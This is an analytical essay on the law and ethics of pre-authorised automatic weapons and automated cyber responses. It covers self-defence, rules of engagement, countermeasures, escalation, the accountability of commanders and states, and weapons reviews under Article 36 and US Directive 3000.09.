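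A response authorised in advance can meet the requirement of proportionality more easily than that of necessity. Suppose a battery automatically returns fire on artillery that shells a border village. Whoever authorises it can limit it to three shells, aimed only at the gun that fired, and only within a minute of the last incoming round. These limits make a disproportionate response unlikely. Returning fire may also be necessary, because artillery that has fired once may well fire again. But if the other side's general has just telephoned to say that the shelling was a mistake and that he has stopped it, there may be no need to fire, and the battery would still do so unless somebody passed on the message.

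In May 2020 North Korean troops fired four rounds at a South Korean guard post, and the South Koreans fired back 32 minutes later. The American-led United Nations Command could not determine whether the North Korean shots were accidental, and found that both sides had violated the armistice. A faster reply would have looked more like defence, but it would have left less time to find out whether the shots were deliberate.

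Critics think the Court's approach leaves states too exposed. William Taft, then the US government's chief international lawyer, argued that allowing defensive force only against grave attacks would encourage small ones. Judge Bruno Simma, in a separate opinion, would have allowed limited and immediate military measures against lesser attacks. His approach could permit defensive fire from a ship's gun or a small return of fire, but could hardly justify an automatic strike on a distant oil platform.

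### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Governments do not expect a ship's captain to ask them for permission before defending the ship. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide that any country can use, distinguishes the defence of a nation from the defence of a military unit, an individual or other specified people. The highest levels of government decide on national self-defence, while a unit's commander may decide to defend the unit. Rules of engagement give commanders this authority in advance. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an American military reference, particularly emphasises situations when a commander may be unable to contact higher authority.

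The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the 2005 American standing rules of engagement, which give unit commanders both a right and an obligation to defend their units against a "hostile act" or "demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, including force that directly impedes the unit's mission. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent from all the facts known to them.

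A missile closing on a ship is a hostile act that radar can usually recognise from the missile's speed and course. Hostile intent is harder to encode because it combines the ability to attack with the intention to do so, and sensors mostly measure ability. Cole and colleagues list signs such as aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, coming within weapon range, directing targeting radar at a ship and ignoring warnings. Software could detect most of these, but Cole and colleagues write that no checklist is conclusive. Under the American rules, too, no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case.

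People who don't intend to attack can produce the same signs. A fishing boat with a broken radio may come closer without answering warnings. A fighter pilot may use his targeting radar only to intimidate. Under the American rules, commanders are to consider whether an aircraft is in distress, is carrying a defector or has been hijacked. A defector might well fly low and fast without answering the radio, much as an attacker would.

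People often judge intent by acting and watching the reaction. Cole and colleagues suggest asking questions over the radio, making signals, firing warning shots, or changing course to see whether the other ship follows. A system could broadcast a warning and wait 30 seconds, but it would still have to interpret a lack of response. It would also need to detect when the other side gives up, because the American rules authorise defensive force only while the hostile act or intent continues.

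A fixed list would also let an enemy who learned it stay just short of every threshold until he was ready to attack, or send a cheap drone to provoke a response. This is presumably why the department blacked out most of its examples of hostile intent before releasing the rules.

Under the American rules, defensive force may exceed the "means and intensity" of the attack but should not exceed what is required to respond decisively. A ship may therefore return rifle fire with a cannon if no smaller weapon will stop the shooter.

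In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Gary Corn, an army colonel and lawyer, argues that the American rules wrongly apply the law of national self-defence to individuals and units, and that the resulting confusion has blurred the line between defending oneself and attacking. This matters for automatic weapons because, if "self-defence" covers any threat that a commander expects at some point, he could switch on a weapon against people who have not yet done anything.

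Cole and colleagues describe a useful control for such cases, in which a government issues a rule but units may use it only after a named commander approves. The commander can approve its use in a single case or for a particular period, area or mission. For example, he could permit automatic fire at incoming missiles for six hours while ships pass through a strait, but require a person to judge hostile intent throughout.

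### Planning and the right to life

Human rights law is stricter about planning. In March 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Officials had told the soldiers that the three had left a car bomb there, could set it off by remote control and would probably be armed. The three were carrying no weapons or detonator, and their car in Gibraltar contained no bomb, although police later found explosives in another car in Spain.

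In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the soldiers' use of force was "absolutely necessary" to protect people from violence. It accepted that the soldiers had good reason to believe what they had been told, so their decision to shoot did not in itself violate the right to life. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated that right in how officials planned and controlled the operation. Officials had let the suspects cross the border when they could have stopped them, and had not allowed enough for mistakes in the intelligence. The Court also criticised the soldiers' automatic recourse to lethal force, since they had learned to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. The dissenting judges thought the majority was relying on hindsight.

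The soldiers in *McCann* were in roughly the position of a pre-authorised weapon, because other people had already given them the information that would justify shooting. After that judgment, a government defending its use of an automatic gun at a checkpoint would have to show not only that the gun worked as designed, but also that its officials had allowed for error and considered ways to avoid killing anyone.

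The same court considered automatic guns in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), which concerned the East German border. It found that mines and automatic-fire systems, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", had helped to violate rights that East Germany's own constitution protected. The decision leaves open whether a more discriminating system would also have violated those rights. But better sensors would not have made it necessary to kill the people at the border, who were mostly trying to leave.

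### Blocking an attack at home and acting abroad

Most automatic defences on computer networks raise no question of self-defence, because they act only on their owner's system. A firewall drops suspicious traffic, for example, and an antivirus program deletes malware. Mistakes can still hurt people. An attacker who forges a hospital's network address may trick a government firewall into blocking the hospital, though the operator can usually restore the connection once somebody notices.

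A response that changes a computer in another country needs a much stronger justification. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* magazine in 2014 that the agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that could block foreign attacks and automatically strike back. He said attackers could route their traffic through innocent countries, so the system might hit a Russian hospital in reply to an attack from China. The agency did not confirm his account. The uncensored fragments of the American standing rules show that the military had considered acting on intermediary systems by 2005. They mention actions to affect "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally", but the conditions for such actions remain secret.

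Few cyber operations do enough damage to count as an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study by international lawyers, compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force. An operation that opened a dam and drowned people could qualify, but one that stole government files would not.

Below the level of an armed attack, a state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state, but are lawful because that state broke the law first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them.

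| Condition | What the state must show or do | Can a trigger set beforehand meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior wrong | Another state broke an obligation owed to it | Seldom, because malware may come from criminals |
| Attribution | The target state was responsible | Not from a network address alone |
| Notice | Call on that state to stop, then announce the measures and offer talks | Partly, because urgent measures may precede the announcement and offer |
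| Proportionality | Keep the measures in proportion to the injury and the seriousness of the wrong | Partly, through a limit on the effects |
| Reversibility | As far as possible, choose measures that let normal obligations resume | Yes for a temporary block, but not for wiping data |

Countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply rather than to punish it, and must end when it does. They may not involve the use of force. Governments disagree about how much warning the victim state must give. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a duty to give notice in every case, partly because a warning could reveal secret capabilities. If that view is right, the notice requirement does little to restrict automatic responses.

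Attribution is a much larger problem. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic had passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

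In both cases, an automatic system that responded within seconds would have acted on first appearances. The commission's commentary states that a government takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it has misjudged the facts, its response is itself unlawful, even if the mistake was understandable.

An attack relayed through a third country causes a different problem. The system may correctly identify the computer sending the malicious traffic, but the computer's owner may know nothing about it, and the country where it stands has not broken the law merely because an attacker used it. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, a countermeasure may not violate an obligation owed to a third state. A government that knows about an attack from its territory and does nothing may breach its own duties, but it needs time to learn of the attack and respond, which an automatic reply would not give it.

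How serious the problem is depends on whether sovereignty is a separate legal rule in cyberspace. France considers that an unauthorised intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty. Britain denies that such a separate rule exists, so on its view a minor change to a foreign relay might need no special justification. A state using automatic responses must apply the same view to its own actions as to those of other states.

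The plea of necessity avoids the question of attribution, because a state may rely on it against someone who has done nothing wrong. But the peril must be grave and imminent and must threaten an essential interest. The response must be the only way to avert the peril and must not seriously impair another state's essential interests. These conditions are hard to check with an automatic trigger. If blocking the traffic at home would stop the attack, acting abroad is not the only way. If the relay runs a hospital's equipment, shutting it down may do more harm than the attack.

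Unexpected effects are common even when a response is meant to help. In 2003 somebody released the Welchia worm, which removed another worm from infected computers and installed a security update. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in and an American visa system. The worm worked largely as designed, so testing it on a single computer would not have revealed the danger.

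Consent is a safer basis when there is time to obtain it. In 2024 French police began removing the PlugX malware from infected computers, and other governments agreed to a similar operation on computers in their territory. A government could seek such agreements before an attack and respond automatically only in countries that had signed them.

### Japan's scheme of prior approval

Japan adopted a more cautious scheme in May 2025. Its active cyber defence legislation lets specially designated police officers access a server used in an attack and disable it, for example by deleting the malware. They may act when serious harm to life, health or property could follow without urgent action. For unusually organised and planned attacks from abroad, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to take similar measures together with the police. These powers were to take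 effect within 18 months of the law's promulgation.

An independent commission must normally approve the operation beforehand. If there is no time, the officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. Officers who plan to act on a server abroad must also consult the foreign minister. The legislation separately lets the government collect data about communications that pass through Japan or cross its border. Automatic filtering is meant to exclude the content of messages. The commission was given its role partly because critics were concerned about the constitutional protection of the secrecy of communications.

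The commission gives prior approval to a decision made by people, and the law does not authorise a machine to strike back whenever it detects an intrusion. An officer can therefore check whether a server is a relay and whether a domestic block would be enough. A clear weakness is that attackers can change servers within minutes. If most operations turn out to be too urgent for the commission to approve in advance, the emergency route will become the normal one, and most review will happen after the event.

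Japanese law also cannot authorise an intrusion on behalf of the country that hosts the server. An expert panel advising the government in 2024 identified countermeasures and necessity as possible justifications, and found necessity more practical when attribution is uncertain. To rely on necessity, Japan must still meet its strict conditions each time. The commission's approval shows that somebody considered the case, but not that acting abroad was the only option.

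The United States has a looser form of prior authorisation. A 2018 defence act lets the president and the defence secretary authorise military cyber operations only after finding that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a systematic campaign of cyberattacks against the country. The government's March 2026 cyber strategy promised incentives for private firms to identify and disrupt hostile networks, but it does not change what the law permits. A 2015 act protects firms that defend their own systems, but it excludes measures that substantially harm other people's systems. Congress let that act lapse for six weeks in late 2025 before temporarily renewing it.

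European changes have mostly concerned defence at home. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, supports shared detection centres and a reserve of emergency specialists. It gives neither the power to disable a foreign server. Germany's governing parties promised in 2025 to expand active cyber defence as far as the constitution allows.

### When two systems answer each other

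One side's automatic responses also affect the other's. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, lists dangers in a crisis that include false positives, deliberate deception and a "flash crash" between competing algorithms. The term "flash crash" comes from 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another.

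A simple model shows when an exchange grows. Suppose country A answers each attack with a times as much force, and country B answers with b times as much. After n complete exchanges, the force is:

Fₙ = F₀ × (a × b)ⁿ

Here F₀ is the force of the first attack. If a and b are both 1.1, ten exchanges make the attacks nearly seven times as large. If both are 0.9, the attacks shrink to about an eighth of their original size. But if each side overestimates the attack it has suffered by 25%, a system set to 0.9 answers with 1.125 times the actual force, and the attacks grow more than tenfold even if both governments intended to de-escalate.

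Two booksellers' pricing programs escalated in this way on Amazon in 2011. One repeatedly set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price slightly below the first's. The price of a book about flies rose to more than $23 million before anybody noticed. Each program worked as designed, so testing them separately might not have revealed the problem.

There is less evidence that weapons would behave this way. No publicly known conflict has begun because two countries' automatic systems attacked each other. RAND researchers reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a war game, but this was a single game in which people imagined how future systems would work. The model also assumes that each side always has more force available and that nobody intervenes. Guns that shoot only at incoming missiles do not escalate in this way,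 because destroying a missile gives the other side's system nothing to respond to.

People can escalate a conflict without machines. In an experiment published in 2003, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's fingers with the same force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% at each turn, apparently because people feel the pressure they apply less strongly than the pressure they receive. An automatic system with an accurate sensor and a firm limit on its response might escalate less.

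The advantage of human control is that a person can decide not to respond to an attack. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him about 150 people would probably die. He considered that disproportionate to the loss of a drone. An automatic system with a casualty limit could reach the same result, provided that the person who authorised it had set the limit low enough and the casualty estimate was accurate.

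Even a short built-in pause can help. During the 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Five seconds would rarely be enough for two governments to understand an exchange of fire. But if a system can strike back once automatically and then needs a person's permission to strike again, the governments have as long as that person is willing to wait.

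## Who answers for an engagement nobody chose individually

When an automatic system kills someone by mistake, several people have usually contributed to the engagement, but none of them chose it. An engineer wrote the target profile, one officer set the area and the hours, and another switched the system on. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them can fairly be blamed. The law treats punishing a person and making a state pay as separate matters, and making a state pay is much easier.

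### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anything else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument can be put as follows:

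1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for a choice that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, if the weapon really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

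Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He thinks a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and the reasons for it. He accepts that nobody will be to blame for the occasional accident.

Careless programmers are still to blame. But if the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. He compares blaming the programmers of a weapon that learns from experience to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

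Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and only if we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, however, defends punishing machines, and *Constructing Electronic Liability for International Crimes* argues that international criminal law could allow for their liability. Neither idea is much use for a naval gun, which can't suffer or be deprived of anything.

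The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because he took that risk by firing. He thinks it is unfair to hold the commander responsible once his orders no longer determine what the weapon does, and he compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes choices but cannot fully answer for them. The comparison arguably weakens his argument, since most people would blame the commander who sent the child. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. The prosecutors did not have to connect him to anything a particular child had done, much as Iowa's law punishes people for setting a spring gun no matter who walks into it.

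Sparrow also wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Today's recognition software is less predictable than most of the systems he considered, but he says unpredictability alone does not create the responsibility gap. His argument does not yet seem to apply to a drone that looks for tank shapes, because the drone has no purposes of its own. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

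### Answering for the limits

The natural reply to Sparrow is that whoever authorises a system within known limits is responsible for every outcome those limits allow. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in farming country is responsible if it destroys a tractor, even though he did not select that target, because he chose conditions in which a tractor might be mistaken for a tank. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility, so there is no need to find one person who bears all of it.

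This reply works well for most of the weapons discussed so far, but it does not cover a weapon that exceeds its limits. If an enemy hacks a drone and sends it outside its area, the authoriser did not authorise what it does there. He may still be to blame if he knew that the drone was easy to hack. If he had good reason to trust it, and the engineers and testers did their work properly, only the hacker is to blame, or nobody if the cause was a random hardware fault instead of a hack.

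The reply also depends on somebody having known the limits. Before the Tornado shooting, engineers and commanders each had only part of the knowledge. In such cases the tracing condition may not be met, and distributing responsibility does not help much if each person's share is a small and understandable omission. It is more reasonable to blame whoever had the job of bringing the knowledge together, if anyone had that job.

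The hardest case is a harm that the authoriser foresaw and reasonably accepted. Suppose the battery under an air route, from the earlier example, hits an airliner during a two-hour missile attack, although the chance of that was one in 1,000. Its commander is responsible in the sense that he must explain his decision, but he may have a good explanation. If he does, the relatives would know who decided and why, which is what Sparrow says they are owed, but there would be nobody to punish.

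### What a prosecutor must prove

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this to mean virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not usually enough. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) describes a looser standard for war crimes in international law generally, under which recklessness can be enough. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) points out that even this standard is hard to meet if the weapon behaved in a way its user did not expect.

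The length of an authorisation can affect the proof of intent. Over 30 days, the same battery had a 30% chance of hitting a civil aircraft. A commander who accepted that risk might be reckless, but he would not be virtually certain of a mistake. If he left the automatic mode on for a year, the chance would be about 99%, and he could hardly deny knowing that a mistake would happen. The prosecutor would still have to prove a particular crime. Intentionally attacking civilians fits the facts poorly, because the commander wanted to hit missiles. Launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian harm fits better, but the statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive.

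Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to deal with other people's crimes. Justice in Conflict traces it to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission sentenced to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that he had lost contact with many of those troops. Modern law requires the prosecution to prove more. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander must have had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. He must also have known about the crimes, or been at fault in the circumstances for not knowing, and he must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

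Article 86 of Additional Protocol I has a similar rule, but its knowledge test is whether the superior knew, or had information that should have led him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations, and to stop and report violations.

These rules fit automatic weapons badly because they require a subordinate who commits a crime or a breach. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a robot cannot commit a crime, so its commander has nothing to prevent or punish. That is correct for the robot, but a captain can be liable for letting his sergeant keep pointing an automatic gun at a road full of refugees. If an officer authorises a weapon himself, prosecutors can charge him for his own decision without having to show that a subordinate was guilty.

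National law can reach further. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murdering the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014. None of them fired the missile, but they helped bring the launcher into position. The court held that they were guilty even if the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, because the men had no right to shoot down any aircraft. Members of a regular army, who may lawfully attack military aircraft, would have had a much better defence. Many armies also punish their own members for carelessness. Crootof argues that no one should face criminal liability for an autonomous weapon's violation if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

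### The East German border

The closest precedent for convicting people who authorised automatic weapons comes from East Germany, a state at peace. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), three of its former leaders challenged their convictions for deaths at the border with West Germany. Fritz Streletz had been deputy defence minister, Heinz Kessler defence minister and Egon Krenz the country's last communist leader. All three had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions were the basis for orders about the border.

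The case against Streletz and Kessler covered seven deaths, five of them from mines. One victim, 18-year-old Klaus Seifert, stepped on a landmine in 1971 and died after reaching the West. A Berlin court sentenced Streletz to five and a half years in prison and Kessler to seven and a half. Krenz later received six and a half years for four shootings by border guards, so his conviction did not cover any death caused by an automatic device.

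Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated Streletz and Kessler as indirect principals, people who commit a crime through others. It reasoned that the border orders depended on the council's decisions, and that both men knew the orders would be obeyed and that people had died. It did not matter that they had never heard of Klaus Seifert when they sat on the council.

The East German leaders argued before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that their acts had not been crimes when they committed them. The judges unanimously rejected this. East Germany's own constitution and statutes protected life, and the leaders had themselves undermined those laws with secret orders to "annihilate" people who crossed the border. The court said that assessing individual guilt was mainly a matter for the German courts, but also wrote that there was "no doubt" about the men's individual responsibility.

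In a parallel case, the court upheld the conviction of a young border guard. Pellonpää (2001), joined by another judge, partly dissented in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany*, and would have found a violation for the guard but agreed with the result for the leaders. For those two judges at least, the people who made the rules had a weaker case than the guard who carried them out.

*Streletz* supports the view that a person can be guilty of intentionally killing a victim he never selected with a device he never touched, but it applies only partly to war. The regime intended the mines to stop unarmed people from leaving, and they worked as intended. A commander in an armed conflict, by contrast, may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so a wrongful engagement is usually a mistake about who or what the target was. The German convictions were also for homicide under national law, and the question before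 the Strasbourg court was whether that law had been clear enough.

*Streletz* would be strongest as a precedent against someone who deliberately set a weapon's limits to include civilians. An officer might set an automatic gun to fire at anyone who moves in an inhabited street after dark, knowing that residents go out for water. He would know that some of them would die, though not which ones. The case is much weaker support for convicting a captain whose gun hits an airliner he tried to exclude from its targets.

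### When a state pays and nobody is guilty

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. It answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, and if their conduct breaks an international obligation, it must make full reparation. Who controlled the machine is therefore less important. But the state must still have breached an obligation, and many rules on attacks require only what is feasible or reasonable. If a crew did everything feasible and still hit an airliner, the state may owe the victims nothing.

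After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States soon offered compensation to the families, but Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The governments settled in February 1996, before any judgment. In the *Settlement Agreement* (International Court of Justice), the United States expressed "deep regret" and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each. That was part of a $131.8 million payment that also covered disputed bank balances (Iran-US Claims Tribunal, 1996). The agreement contains no admission of liability and states that it is not a legal precedent.

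Having a person choose each target does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. The captain of the *Vincennes* had approved that particular engagement, but according to Crootof, nobody on the ship or in the Navy was ever publicly punished. The East German leaders in *Streletz* had approved no individual engagement, and they went to prison because of what they intended and knew.

Crootof suggests that the United States objected more to the moral blame than to the cost. She proposes a separate category of "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state pays even if nobody committed a crime. For autonomous weapons she wants strict liability, under which the state pays even if nobody was careless. Under negligence, the usual alternative, victims would have to find a careless person among the engineers, testers and officers, and would get nothing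 if there was none.

Strict liability would give a government a reason to use automatic fire less often as well as more carefully. At the Iran Air average, expected compensation for the battery under the air route would be about $25,000 for two hours of automatic fire and about $9 million for 30 days. The larger sum is only about the price of two modern Patriot interceptors, so compensation at this level would help families far more than it would deter a rich state at war.

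The main practical obstacle is finding a court. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. Crootof would prefer a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims. A state with many such weapons seems to have little reason to join, although many states already make voluntary payments. The United States, for example, paid roughly $32 million to civilians or their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

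Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate*, thinks that liability without fault would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. Abraham (2023), in *Frameworks for Accountability*, warns that borrowing directly from domestic tort law can make the rules incoherent. A government could also avoid a rule that covered only autonomous weapons by seating someone at the console to press a button. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, largely removes that incentive by extending liability without fault to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. But this would cost states much more, so they are less likely to accept it.

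### The records an authoriser should leave

Whichever form of responsibility applies, somebody has to be able to reconstruct the decision. German judges could do this because the East German state had kept so many written records. In Krenz's case, they traced the instructions from the ruling party's leadership and the defence council through the military command to the guards who fired. An automatic weapon needs a similar record, and part of it has to exist before the weapon fires.

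The limits of an authorisation are the easiest part to record. An investigator needs the target profile and software version, the area, the start and end times, the maximum number of engagements and the means of stopping the weapon. The record should also name the people who authorised and activated the weapon, and include any later changes. If an airliner is shot down and the record contains only "automatic mode approved", nobody can tell whether the weapon acted within its authorisation or exceeded it.

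The authoriser should also record what he knew. For an air defence battery, that includes the expected civil traffic, the tested error rate and any known faults. On *Gettysburg*, a signed list of known faults would have shown whether a warning about the identification equipment had reached the captain or stopped with someone else. The record also matters for command responsibility, which under article 86 depends on the information a superior had.

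The reasons for an authorisation are the hardest thing to reconstruct once everyone knows how the engagement ended. The authoriser should explain why human approval would have been too slow, what advantage he expected and why he did not choose a smaller area or a shorter time. In an emergency, a few sentences may be enough. If the authorisation lasts for weeks, he should have to give his reasons again at each renewal, since the first ones may no longer apply.

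The Cove proposes something similar for Australian officers who approve targets recommended by AI. The operator would read out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. After the strike, the unit would file a review that includes how people checked the target. These are suggestions for units to try. A pre-authorised weapon would need a different version, because nobody is there to read anything out. The system would have to log sensor readings and the reason each target matched, and investigators could compare that log with the limits the authoriser had signed.

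Good records do not guarantee accountability. Officers who fear prosecution may copy the same safe phrases into every authorisation, and a government can keep the whole file secret. An independent investigator with access to the originals would reduce both problems. Victims' families would also need at least a summary of the file to learn who made the decision and why.

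## National policies and legal reviews before a system is fielded

A captain who activates an automatic gun relies on tests that engineers ran years earlier and on a legal review, in which lawyers decided that the navy could use the gun lawfully. When a weapon picks its own targets, this review may be the last time a lawyer looks at how it picks them, whereas the review of a rifle settles little about whom soldiers will shoot.

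### The duty in article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies equally to states that import weapons and states that make them. A government that buys a foreign drone may use the seller's test data but must reach its own legal conclusion.

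More than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia, have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires them to carry out reviews. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol.

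Enforcement is weak because each state reviews its own weapons, need not publish the result and is not subject to inspection. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure. Reviewers normally ask whether a weapon can be lawful in an armed conflict, not whether the state may use force at all. A favourable review of a system that strikes back at foreign launchers would therefore not establish whether a particular strike was lawful self-defence.

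### Why the settings need reviewing too

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner. The settings of a pre-authorised weapon determine some of what a soldier would otherwise decide, so they are part of its expected use.

A review that approves a gun without distinguishing between its settings approves all of them, even if their risks differ. Suppose a navy's gun has two settings. The first fires only at objects flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, which is fairly safe over most seas. The second fires at anything that does not answer an identification challenge, so it could kill an airliner's passengers if the transponder failed.

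A useful review would approve the weapon within stated limits, including the target profile, maximum area and running time, expected civilian traffic and crew training. A commander could authorise anything within those limits but would need new advice to exceed them. Reviewers assessing Patriot for the 2003 war in Iraq might have noticed that its target criteria were too broad for the weapons Iraq had, but they probably would have missed this if they had reviewed only the launcher and missile.

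Armed forces can reasonably object that repeating the whole legal review after each update would leave crews with old software when an enemy may change its drones every month. It seems enough to repeat the review when an update changes what the weapon may treat as a target, or when a commander wants to use the weapon somewhere quite different. A weapon that altered its own target profile after fielding would be much harder to deal with, because the profile in use would no longer be the one the lawyers had approved.

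### Directive 3000.09: the standard and the tests

The United States has published the most detailed national policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It begins with a flexible standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and then specifies what designers must do to make that judgement possible.

Some of these requirements concern the operator's controls. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Patriot crews would have benefited from these features before the accidental launch of April 2003.

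Engineers must next verify that the hardware and software meet the specification, validate that the specification suits the task, and then test the weapon in realistic conditions. The tests must account for enemy countermeasures and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". After later changes to the system, engineers must check that its critical safety features still work. Weapons that use AI must also be quick to reprogram, so that somebody can correct bad behaviour when it appears.

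The directive sets no maximum error rate, and low rates are very hard to demonstrate. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly:

p ≈ 3 / n

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that a battery misclassifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about three million. Given how often Patriot batteries observed friendly aircraft in 2003, even the stricter standard would not have been excessive. No army will run three million live trials, so armies have to rely on simulation, which covers only the situations that somebody thought to simulate. Limits on where and how long the weapon operates are partly a response to this uncertainty.

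### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

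At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and "accounts for risks to non-targets". Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. At the second stage, the officials look for test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in service.

Under the 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The 2012 version had no such list. This is the best part of the revision, because officials now approve a weapon for particular uses. Whether a change requires a new review depends on the word "substantially", which the directive uses for the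 size of the change but does not define.

The directive gives no reason for excluding mines and cyber capabilities. Mines already had treaty rules and a separate American policy, and cyber operations have their own chain of approval, much of it secret. Excluding mines is still odd, because people have less control over each engagement with a mine than with nearly any weapon the directive covers. The review also does not cover research. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced American programmes, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, were still at the experimental stage that comes before the review.

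### Defences that skip the senior review

The directive exempts two kinds of operator-supervised weapon from the senior review. It also exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming, against equipment. An exempt weapon must still pass its tests and a legal review, and officials must document why it is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding.

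The main exemption is for weapons like Phalanx and Patriot, and the table quotes its conditions. The directive does not explain those conditions, so the reasons given here are inferences.

| Condition | Probable reason | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| "Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" | A person can stop a mistaken engagement | The supervisor may lack time or information |
| "used to select and engage materiel targets" | Missiles and drones have nobody on board and cannot surrender | A crewed aircraft also counts as materiel |
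| "for local defense" | The crew knows the surroundings, and the weapon does not go hunting | No maximum distance |
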